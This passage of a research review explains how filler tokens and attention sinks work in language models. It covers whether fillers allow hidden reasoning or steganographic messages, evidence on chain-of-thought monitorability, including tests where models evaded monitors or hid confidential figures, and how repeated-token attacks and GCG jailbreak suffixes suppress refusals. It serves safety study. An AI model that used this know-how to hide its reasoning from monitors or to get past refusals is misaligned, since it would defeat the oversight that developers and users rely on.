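| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations use made-up variable names. For example, if *bec* is 50 and *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, what is twice *cad* minus 29? The model has to work from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129, with nothing to recall. Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier version because it did so poorly on the original.

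With a counting filler, DeepSeek V3 improved only slightly on two-fact sums, even though 135 of its 1,500 answers went from wrong to right. A good number of others must therefore have gone from right to wrong.

Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in words, followed instructions to do so in 71% of 1,300 attempts at the equations. In those attempts, its accuracy was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting numbers. It reasoned in words only 1% of the time, so discarding the attempts that didn't follow instructions probably distorted these scores much less than it did Claude Opus 4.6's.

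### One sum followed through the model

Suppose DeepSeek V3 has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), with a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots first have to get information from the question. On the one-fact questions, Brauer and colleagues found that 70% to 90% of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples at the start of the prompt. Without fillers, the question receives at most 16%, in layer 40. With fillers, it receives 3% or 4% in that layer, while ten dots together receive 13% and a hundred dots 18%.

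The fillers in turn give the question 5% to 12% of their attention in the middle layers, and later fillers attend to earlier ones, so information can travel from the question through the fillers to the answer. But a high attention weight doesn't show that useful information travels this way, because attention sinks also get high weights.

Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and position, kept only the number tokens, and counted how often the top one was correct. In questions with ten dots that the model answered correctly, the first number (74 in this example) was clearest at the word "Filler:" just before the dots, where it ranked first in 79% of cases at layer 50. The second number (6) was clearest at one of the dots, in 58% of cases at layer 51. The sum (80) was clearest at the answer position, in 88% of cases at layer 59, one layer before the output.

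The two facts are at different positions but almost the same depth. The model may recall them before layer 50, because the logit lens works best in late layers and can miss a number that earlier layers store in another form. Without fillers, the sum was still clear at the answer position, but the two facts were faint and not separated.

When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, the filler positions usually still showed the two facts but not their sum. Across all filler positions combined, the two facts were the top two numbers in 55% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones. The sum was among the top two in 2% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models recalled both facts but failed to add them.

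When the model answers wrongly, the correct sum is missing partly by definition, because close to the output the lens shows the answer that the model is about to give. The facts are still present, which is more informative. They even become easier to find, because the sum no longer takes up top places.

Some other questions seem to go wrong earlier, when the model fails to recall a city it needs. When a question required the capital of a country or state, the city's name was among the top two words in about 58% of right answers for both DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In wrong answers, this fell to 48% for DeepSeek V3 and 42% for Kimi K2.

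When DeepSeek V3 writes out its working for the equations, each value appears in the hidden states just before the position where the model writes it. With 25 dots instead, the values are spread across the filler positions and appear in the same order across the layers as when the model answers without fillers. This fits the theory that fillers add width but not depth, because the model goes through the same steps at more positions. Perhaps the model is more accurate with fillers because it gets several attempts at the same calculation. However, Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye, from heatmaps averaged over 500 questions from one task.

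### Swapping what the fillers hold

Finding a number at a dot doesn't show that the model uses it. Brauer and colleagues tested whether it does with KV-cache transplants, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on two questions that share a number but need different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). They then copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the silicon run (the donor) into the Mozart run (the target), changing nothing else. If the fillers held nothing about the question, 107 would be as unlikely an answer as before.

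In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of those where the donor run had been right and the target run wrong. In 409 pairs of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of those pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so it mostly disrupted the calculation.

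They also checked whether the positions identified by the logit lens are the ones that matter. They used two-fact sums with 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions, and pairs that differed in only one fact. A position counted as holding a fact if the lens ranked that fact first there in more than 15% of examples.

| Fact that differs | Positions replaced | Places gained by donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
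|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 that hold it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 that hold it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

In both cases, less than a third of the positions produced most of the effect, so the lens had found numbers that the model uses, at roughly the right positions.

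The transplants show that the fillers hold information specific to the question and that the answer depends on it, since copying a signal that was the same for every question would change nothing. Full swaps are rare, probably because the answer position can still attend to the original question, which the transplant leaves in place.

It is less certain what the model takes from the fillers. Since both questions add 93, the model would answer 107 whether it took silicon's 14 from the fillers and added 93 or copied a finished 107. The first explanation is more likely, because the positions that hold a fact have most of the effect and the sum appears mainly just before the answer. But these results don't rule out copying, since one position can hold both a fact and the sum.

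The transplants also don't show that fillers help because of the numbers stored in them. DeepSeek V3 gets 54% of the one-fact questions right without any fillers, so it can do the same calculation elsewhere. When the fillers hold a copy, the model might use it without becoming more accurate. Because a transplant changes only what differs between two questions, it also can't measure any benefit from a signal that is the same in both.

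Filler can help even when it provides only a constant signal that doesn't depend on the question, as Baherwani and colleagues found with Qwen3-235B. In one test, with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, multiplication accuracy was 64% without filler, 67.0% with it, and 67.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question. Running the same test on DeepSeek V3's equations, where filler nearly doubles accuracy, would show how much of that gain depends on information from the question reaching the filler.

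The two sets of results also differ in where the information is. Baherwani and colleagues could not read anything useful about the variable-counting task from any single filler position, and their probes worked only on an average over all of them. In DeepSeek V3, the first fact of a sum can be read from a single position. The models and tasks both differ, so either could be the reason.

*The Temporal Residual* (2026) comes closer to showing that the contents of filler positions cause the gain, but in a modified type of model. This model carries a state from each position to the next, so each filler adds a sequential step of computation, which fillers in an ordinary transformer can't do. After training with fillers, the modified model was 10 points more accurate with them than without, while a standard model trained on the same data got worse. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler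 positions removed the gain. Accuracy didn't improve with up to 16 fillers, and most of the gain came between 64 and 1,024.

### Reading fillers without knowing the answer

To make the heatmaps, Brauer and colleagues had to know which numbers to look for. An auditor usually wouldn't, so they also built a decoding method that needs no training and no correct answers. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
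2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions, and keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens.
3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or things the first model was working on.

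If $P_e(t \mid \ell, p)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ for question $e$, the total score is roughly

$$S_e(t) = \sum_{\ell,\,p}\Big(P_e(t \mid \ell, p) - \bar{P}(t \mid \ell, p)\Big),$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average over questions. The subtraction removes tokens that are always likely at a position, such as the dot. It can also remove useful ones. When the filler is a row of counting numbers, small numbers are likely in every question, and subtracting the average can hide one that is part of the calculation.

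One of the lists had the Chinese character for boron at the top, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np" and "uranium" appeared further down. A reader who knows some chemistry can guess that the model was adding the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93). The judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw neither the question nor the model's answer.

The next table shows how often the method found the intermediate values in questions the model answered correctly. Without a judge, a value counted as found if it was among the top two numbers or words on the list. With Sonnet as the judge, it had to be among Sonnet's first two guesses. For two-fact sums, both facts had to be found.

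| Task | Model | No judge | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

For the equations, the target was the value of the variable in the middle of the chain (79 in the example above). When that value wasn't the top number, the top number was the next value in the chain two thirds of the time. Other steps were harder to find. The first product (100 in the example) was among the top five numbers only 42% of the time.

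A judge could score well by guessing, so Brauer and colleagues gave it lists from the wrong questions. On two-fact sums with ten dots, Sonnet's accuracy as the judge for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to zero, which rules out general guesswork. When they kept only the numbers in the correct lists, its accuracy over all the two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. Sonnet evidently relies on words such as element names to decide which numbers matter.

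In a third control, Brauer and colleagues left the words in place but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet still found both facts 39% of the time in DeepSeek V3 and 28% in Kimi K2. They take the drop as evidence that the judge picks numbers from the list rather than working them out. But 39% is far from zero, so the judge probably did work out an atomic number from an element's name in many cases. Those cases still count as reading the hidden states, since the name came from them, but they also depend on chemical knowledge from the judge model.

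The judge's instructions also gave it some help. The "neutral" prompt told it that the model was doing a calculation and asked for two specific numbers. The letter-task prompt asked only what thing the model was thinking about, and telling the judge to look for a city raised accuracy on capitals by up to 13 points. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is working on would probably do worse than the table suggests.

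### What these tools can miss

The logit lens can find only information that corresponds to tokens in the model's vocabulary, such as numbers, elements and cities. It is poorly suited to finding a probability spread over several possible answers, or information in attention patterns or in directions of the hidden state that match no word. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks that split cleanly into nameable steps, in models that weren't trained to hide anything.

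A better lens may not solve this. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), corrects for the way that representations change between layers. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

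$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 using a hundred texts. The two facts and the sum were clearest at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens, and accuracies were within two points. The readings therefore don't depend on which of the two lenses is used, but both lenses decode into single tokens, so both can miss information that no single token expresses.

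Single tokens can still reveal more than numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's hidden states during safety tests, when the model seemed to recognise that the situation wasn't real. A judge might infer a more complicated idea from several related words. Nobody has shown this for filler positions, where all the decoded values were numbers or names.

The method also requires every hidden state at the filler positions, so outside researchers can't use it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. A company could use it on its own models.

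### How fillers differ from sinks

A filler dot and a BOS token both appear to have no content, and both can draw a lot of attention. Brauer and colleagues distinguish them by function, writing that sinks such as BOS "absorb excess softmax mass rather than carry information". The transplants show that what fillers hold, by contrast, depends on the question and affects the answer.

The same transplant at BOS would do nothing in an ordinary language model, because BOS has the same keys and values in every prompt. A filler token after the question can have different keys and values for different questions, and in DeepSeek V3 those differences affect the answer.

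One token can have both functions. A dot might hold the number 74 for some heads to read, while other heads with nothing to add use it as a sink. In the two-fact test, the 41 positions where the lens didn't show the first fact had little effect on the answer when that fact changed. Some of them hold the second fact, but others may do little except absorb attention. Transplants can't show which positions are sinks, because sinks hold much the same thing in every run. Researchers would also have to measure the value vectors at each dot, as with punctuation.

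## Do these tokens give a model a way to hide goals or messages?

Filler tokens can help a model follow a rule without writing out its reasoning, but the researchers who tested this gave the model the rule. There is little evidence so far that models use meaningless tokens to pursue their own goals or send messages. Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable anyway, mainly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

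### Computation, goals and messages

Discussions of meaningless tokens often conflate hidden computation, hidden objectives and steganography. Hidden computation occurs, for example, when DeepSeek V3 internally represents the atomic number of tungsten at a row of dots. A hidden objective is a goal that a model acts on without revealing it. Steganography means encoding a message in innocent-looking text so that only an intended recipient can read it.

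A model can compute at filler tokens, have a hidden goal or hide a message without doing the other two. A model that adds two numbers at a row of dots may be doing exactly what the user asked. A model with a hidden goal could cover it with a misleading explanation in plain English, without using filler tokens. A model that hides a password in a poem at the user's request is using steganography, but not for a secret goal of its own.

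Rewriting a model's text before passing it on might destroy a coded message, but it can't undo computation the model has already done in its hidden states.

### How many bits filler can carry

Text can carry a message only if it could have been different. If a model writes text $k$ with probability $p_k$, its choice carries on average

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

bits of information. A fixed row of 100 dots has a probability of 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$, it carries zero bits. When there are $N$ possible texts, the most the choice can carry is $\log_2 N$ bits, which happens when all of them are equally likely.

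| What the model can choose | Possible texts | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 100 dots) | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of 17 types of filler | 17 | 4.1 bits |
| How many dots, from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| One of 17 words at each of 100 positions | 17¹⁰⁰ | 409 bits |

A real model's filler would probably carry much less. If the model writes 100 dots 99% of the time and 50 dots the rest of the time, the choice carries 0.08 bits on average. The recipient also has to know the code, and a model that varied its filler more to send more bits would be easier to notice.

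The zero in the first row applies only to the text. The hidden states behind the dots can hold a lot of information, and later tokens in the same run can attend to them. But another model that receives only the dots doesn't receive those states. Even a copy of the same model that rereads the question and the dots would only recompute what it could already work out from the question.

The same arithmetic limits hidden reasoning, because a fixed row of dots can't carry a result from a model's top layer back to its bottom layer. To carry back any number from 0 to 999, the text would need at least 1,000 possible variations, or about 10 bits. So an ordinary transformer can't secretly reason through more dependent steps than its layers allow unless it also encodes intermediate results in its text, which would be steganography.

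Sinks and registers are even less suited to sending messages. BOS has the same hidden state in every prompt, so it can't carry a message, and a model discards its registers at the output, so no reader receives them. Punctuation can vary enough to encode a message, but a code based on commas and dashes would be ordinary text steganography and would work just as well if the commas weren't attention sinks.

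### Applying a rule to an unwritten answer

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler tokens could help a model with a second, less visible task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had to multiply two four-digit numbers without written reasoning. The system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions and is usually hidden from users, required the model to write "N/A" instead of the product if the correct product had a certain property.

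The table shows how often the models wrote "N/A" when the rule required it, with no filler and with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler.

| Property of the product $x$ | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| $x$ leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| $4x$ leaves 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

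Opus 4.5 improved by 11 points on the easiest rule and did not improve significantly on the other two. It was as accurate as usual on products that the rule didn't cover, so it wasn't just writing "N/A" more often. About a quarter of the 1,000 products were odd, so the 11-point gain is only about 27 problems.

Qwen3-235B's gains were much larger, but they came with lower accuracy on the main task. Its accuracy on the remaining products fell from 69.4% to 52.1% with the odd-number rule and from 69.8% to 44.5% with the division-by-3 rule.

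Baherwani and colleagues point out that the model has to work out a property of an answer it hasn't yet produced. For the easiest rule, it can do this without computing the answer. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the last digits of 4,317 and 2,685 show that their product is odd. The product's remainder after dividing by 3 also follows from the factors' remainders. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-235B learned a shortcut of this kind.

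It is therefore unclear how much the filler helped with computation. Without filler, Qwen3-235B never wrote "N/A", even though checking two digits should be easy for a model that gets most four-digit products right. The filler, which the model wrote itself in this test, may only have made it start following the rule. Blocking the filler's attention to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did for plain multiplication, would help distinguish these explanations.

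The experiment also doesn't show a model hiding a goal of its own. The rule was in the prompt, and the model marked each case with a conspicuous "N/A". Only the check itself was hidden. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't claim that fillers would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

### Training a model to use filler

Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on Opus 4.5's replies gave Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler tokens. This matters because a developer might produce this ability by accident if training could easily strengthen it.

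The reinforcement learning runs came close to testing whether a model would invent a code. Qwen3-235B wrote its own filler, and its prompt said it could encode its reasoning in the choice and order of the filler tokens. In one run on multiplication, it dropped most types of filler after about 30 training steps and kept mainly colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. On 10,000 test problems after training, it scored 73.3% with random numbers it chose itself, hardly better than with no filler. Storing useful intermediate results in those numbers should have raised its score.

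This is only weak evidence that models won't learn such a code. Training adjusted the model based on its answers, not its fillers, so any pressure to choose informative fillers was indirect. Baherwani and colleagues' other attempts to train the model to hide useful information in its written reasoning also largely failed, because the model found easier ways to earn the reward.

### Messages in ordinary text

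The evidence for steganography comes from ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues cite two earlier results. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained language models to encode reasoning steps in text that looked normal to readers. Mathew and colleagues (2024) found that models can start to collude through hidden messages when their training rewards are badly designed, and that paraphrasing the text isn't enough to prevent it.

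*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov et al., 2025) reports preliminary experiments in which commercial models were prompted to hide messages. The models reached up to 65% accuracy with 24-bit messages, which have about 17 million possible values, and most messages went undetected. Open models trained to hide messages reached up to 60% accuracy with 4-bit messages, which have 16 possible values.

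Hiding a short message is easier than hiding a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a programming task. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. That conclusion doesn't extend to messages, because in another test both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, hid confidential figures in a document.

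None of the studies of sinks, registers and punctuation described above reports a model using these tokens to send messages. But those studies set out to explain how attention works, and a search for hidden messages would need a different design.

### Why developers want to keep reasoning readable

The main argument for monitoring written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They argued that models that reason in human language give overseers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour. They also called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect it.

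Korbak and colleagues did not assume that written reasoning is always honest. Their argument, as Baherwani and colleagues summarise it, is that a model may not need written reasoning for a simple task but often has to write down the steps of a complex one. This need comes from the limit on depth, which filler tokens don't remove. Monitoring could still weaken if models learned to control what they write while reasoning, or became able to solve harder problems without writing anything.

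Evidence from March 2026 was reassuring because it suggested that models have little control over how they write their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. Each model followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of its reasoning traces. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5% of the time.

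Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI cautioned that the test measures how well a model follows a user's instructions, which is only a proxy for how well it could deliberately deceive a monitor. OpenAI didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and proposed using the test as an early warning.

Six months later, OpenAI reported that in reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, whereas in March OpenAI had seen control decline in a small open model. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

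In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. Its written reasoning was in effect filler, though Astra may not have needed filler to recall a name.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any steps, has a 50% chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

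### Recurrent depth

One possible reason for Astra's ability is a change in its architecture. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

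A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. If a model with four layers runs all of them three times, each token gets a chain of 12 dependent steps instead of four. Filler tokens can't lengthen this chain. A model with a longer chain can get further through a problem before it has to write anything down.

Hashim quotes Greenblatt, who said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do little in one step, so by this account Astra would still have to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

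OpenAI's later publications don't establish how much recurrence contributed. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but those changes could still explain its ability to do without written reasoning. The two abilities are correlated, and OpenAI was still investigating why control had increased.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, treats them separately. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before it learns to act as an assistant). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*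 (2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

The perplexity result matters more than the dispute over Astra, because language model developers are always trying to lower perplexity. If the result holds, models will need less written reasoning as they improve, whatever their architecture. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) likewise says that the ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is gradually diminishing.

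Compared with this trend, filler tokens are a small concern. Their benefits are modest and vary between models, and a monitor can easily flag a long row of dots, though ordinary-looking text would be harder to flag. Repeating the question can work as well as dots, so unnecessary sentences in a model's reasoning might also give it extra positions to compute at, but Baherwani and colleagues did not test this.

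Training might make written reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. But a model whose reasoning predicts its answer well could still do part of the work in hidden states that the text doesn't describe.

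## Which attacks and failures work through attention sinks?

Attention sinks help cause at least one known failure, in which a language model told to repeat a word many times stops and writes unrelated text. They also seem to help some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Researchers have linked sinks to an image attack that makes models describe things that aren't there, and to a backdoor that restores knowledge a developer tried to remove. The evidence that sinks cause these two is weaker. Most of the experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024.

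### Why a long run of one word looks like a first word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to keep repeating a single word, eventually wrote other text instead, some of it memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of failure to attention sinks in open models.

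The problem starts in the first attention layer, where a token's query in Llama 2 is nearly at right angles to its own key, so heads give the token itself a low score and attend mostly to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so it alone receives its own value vector unmixed, and later layers use that to identify a token as the first.

A long run of one word produces almost the same result. Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens, such as BOS and an instruction, followed by $n$ copies of another token. The position encoding in these models changes only queries and keys, so in the first layer every copy has the same value vector $v$. At the last copy, a head's output is

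$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j v_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\Big) v,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on ordinary token $j$. If the repeated token were the whole text, the output would simply be $v$. The difference between the two is

$$o - v = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j (v_j - v),$$

which depends on how much attention still goes to the ordinary tokens. Attention scores can differ only by a limited amount, so the weight on any one token is at most $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If no value vector is longer than $r$, then

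$$\lVert o - v \rVert \le \frac{2rkc}{n}.$$

The difference therefore shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

For example, suppose five tokens come before the run and each scores 3 points higher than each copy. Since $e^3 \approx 20$, the five tokens together get about as much attention as 100 copies. They take 91% of the head's attention after 10 copies, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000.

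Yona and colleagues proved that, in a transformer with any number of layers, as a run of one repeated word grows, the last copy's final hidden state approaches the one it would have if that word were the entire text. They also tested the first layer of Llama 2 with up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". Its output moved clearly towards the output for the single word, even though the prompt still began with BOS and a few other words.

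### From false sinks to unrelated text

Once the first layer has marked the copies of a repeated token as first tokens, the model turns them into attention sinks, as it does with BOS. In Llama 2 7B, neuron 7890 in the second layer produces the first token's massive activation, and it responds to the copies too. Their hidden states become very large, and later layers give repeated copies of "the" about as much attention as they normally give the first token.

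Yona and colleagues found neurons with this function in four models. When they set the neurons to zero, the hidden states of BOS and of the repeated words both shrank, so the same neurons cause both the real sink and the false ones. The number of copies needed to create a false sink varied a good deal.

| Model | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
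| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

One reason the output might then go wrong is the false sinks themselves, which Yona and colleagues emphasise. With hundreds of them, attention goes to the wrong places and heads can no longer switch off reliably.

The theorem also implies a more direct reason why the model stops repeating the word. If the final hidden state at the last position is nearly the same as for a text containing only that word, the model will predict whatever might follow the word at the start of a document. The instruction to keep repeating it will have almost no influence, and the model will start writing something new.

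### A repair that changes one neuron

To stop the false sinks, Yona and colleagues took the sink neuron's activation at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and copied it to every later token, including those the model generates. The first token remains a sink, but no later token can become one through this neuron.

The repair reduced the problem in the published examples and had little effect on five standard benchmarks. Scores for Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, although all five of Mistral's scores fell slightly.

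This is good evidence that false sinks help cause the failure, because the repair leaves the repeated words in the prompt and changes only the neuron that turns them into sinks. The evidence would be stronger if Yona and colleagues had measured how often models diverged with and without the repair. They also acknowledge that the repair doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Under a causal mask, a long enough run of repeated words will still outweigh whatever came before it.

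Repeating the words "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no false sinks in Llama 2. The theorem also covers these words, but only as the number of repetitions grows without limit, so they may just need more repetitions. Yona and colleagues suggest that other factors are involved.

Filtering out long repetitions wouldn't solve the problem. Yona and colleagues found that different heads in Llama 2's first layer mark different groups of tokens, so text made of different tokens from a single group can create false sinks without repeating anything. They didn't measure how often such text makes the model diverge, and they found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2.

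Other models may not have this weakness. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2 detects the first position mainly from its position vector. Repeating a word doesn't change the position vectors, so it shouldn't create false sinks through that circuit.

### The unexplained link to training data

The repeated-word failure became well known because ChatGPT sometimes recited its training data when asked to repeat a word. Yona and colleagues say they don't know how attention sinks lead to these leaks.

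Their own example comes from Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data. Given 50 copies of a short word, the model wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that resembles a web page in its training data. But the paragraph is a paraphrase, and many introductions to 3D printing describe the same steps. Pythia is also not among the four models where they identified sink neurons, so the leak may not have involved a sink.

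Losing track of its instructions would plausibly lead a model to begin a new document, but that doesn't explain why it would copy an existing one word for word.

Anyone who can type a long prompt can try this attack, and it worked on ChatGPT, a closed model, in 2023. Whether false sinks caused this is unknown, because finding them requires access to the model's hidden states. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is the newest model in which Yona and colleagues traced the circuit.

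### How a suffix can weaken a refusal

Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens, often gibberish, after a harmful request. Attackers usually find these suffixes with an automatic search that requires a model's weights. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Some suffixes work for many requests, and some also work on models other than the one the attacker used to find them.

Models' refusals depend largely on a direction in the residual stream called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues, in work summarised by MATS, an AI safety research programme, found that adding this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, while disabling it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. They also found that adversarial suffixes prevent the direction from spreading through the model, which could explain how a suffix prevents a refusal.

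An attention sink in the suffix could do this in two ways. Let $\hat{r}$ be a vector of length one that points in the refusal direction. For a token $i$ that comes after the suffix, a head's contribution to refusal is

$$\hat{r} \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \in \text{request}} \alpha_{ij}\,(\hat{r} \cdot v_j) + \sum_{j \in \text{suffix}} \alpha_{ij}\,(\hat{r} \cdot v_j) + \text{other tokens}.$$

The suffix can take attention away from the request, which lowers the weights in the first sum. Its value vectors can also point away from refusal, which makes the second sum negative.

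A suffix that acts as an attention sink can reverse a head's push towards refusal, rather than just weaken it, only if its value vectors are nonzero. Suppose that the request gets half of the head's attention, that its value vectors each contribute 1 in the refusal direction, and that the other tokens contribute nothing. The head then adds 0.5 towards refusal. If a suffix takes 80% of the attention and everything else shrinks in proportion, the request's share falls to 10%. If the suffix's value vectors are zero, the head still adds 0.1 towards refusal. If they contribute −0.5 each, the total is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the head pushes against refusal.

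*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) supports the idea that suffix sinks pass something on. It reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, and that these sinks change the residual stream along the refusal direction. The changes add up across layers and suppress refusal. These sinks would thus be quite different from BOS, which passes on almost nothing.

The researchers also found that strengthening the influence of the suffix sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. Both percentages are relative. A 276% increase makes the success rate 3.76 times as high, so the original rate in that case was at most about 27%. An 84% reduction would turn a success rate of 50% into 8%.

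Since attack success changed in both directions, the suffix sinks probably help cause the jailbreaks. But weakening a token's influence also weakens anything else it passes on, so it's less certain that the effect comes from the token's role as a sink. To test this, researchers could keep the attention weight on the suffix fixed and remove only the part of its value vectors along the refusal direction. If the attack then failed, the contents of the sink would be responsible.

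Suffixes that push harder against the refusal direction also seem more likely to transfer to other models, according to a June 2026 article listed by MCML, a German machine learning centre. Transfer also depended on how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without any suffix, and on how far the suffix moved the hidden state in other directions. Similarity in meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer.

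### Is attention hijacking the same mechanism?

Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, describe what looks like the same effect. Chat software wraps each user message in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The last of these tokens come after the suffix and just before the answer. They found that GCG suffixes dominate what these last tokens receive through attention, which they call hijacking. The suffixes that work for the most requests also hijack attention most strongly.

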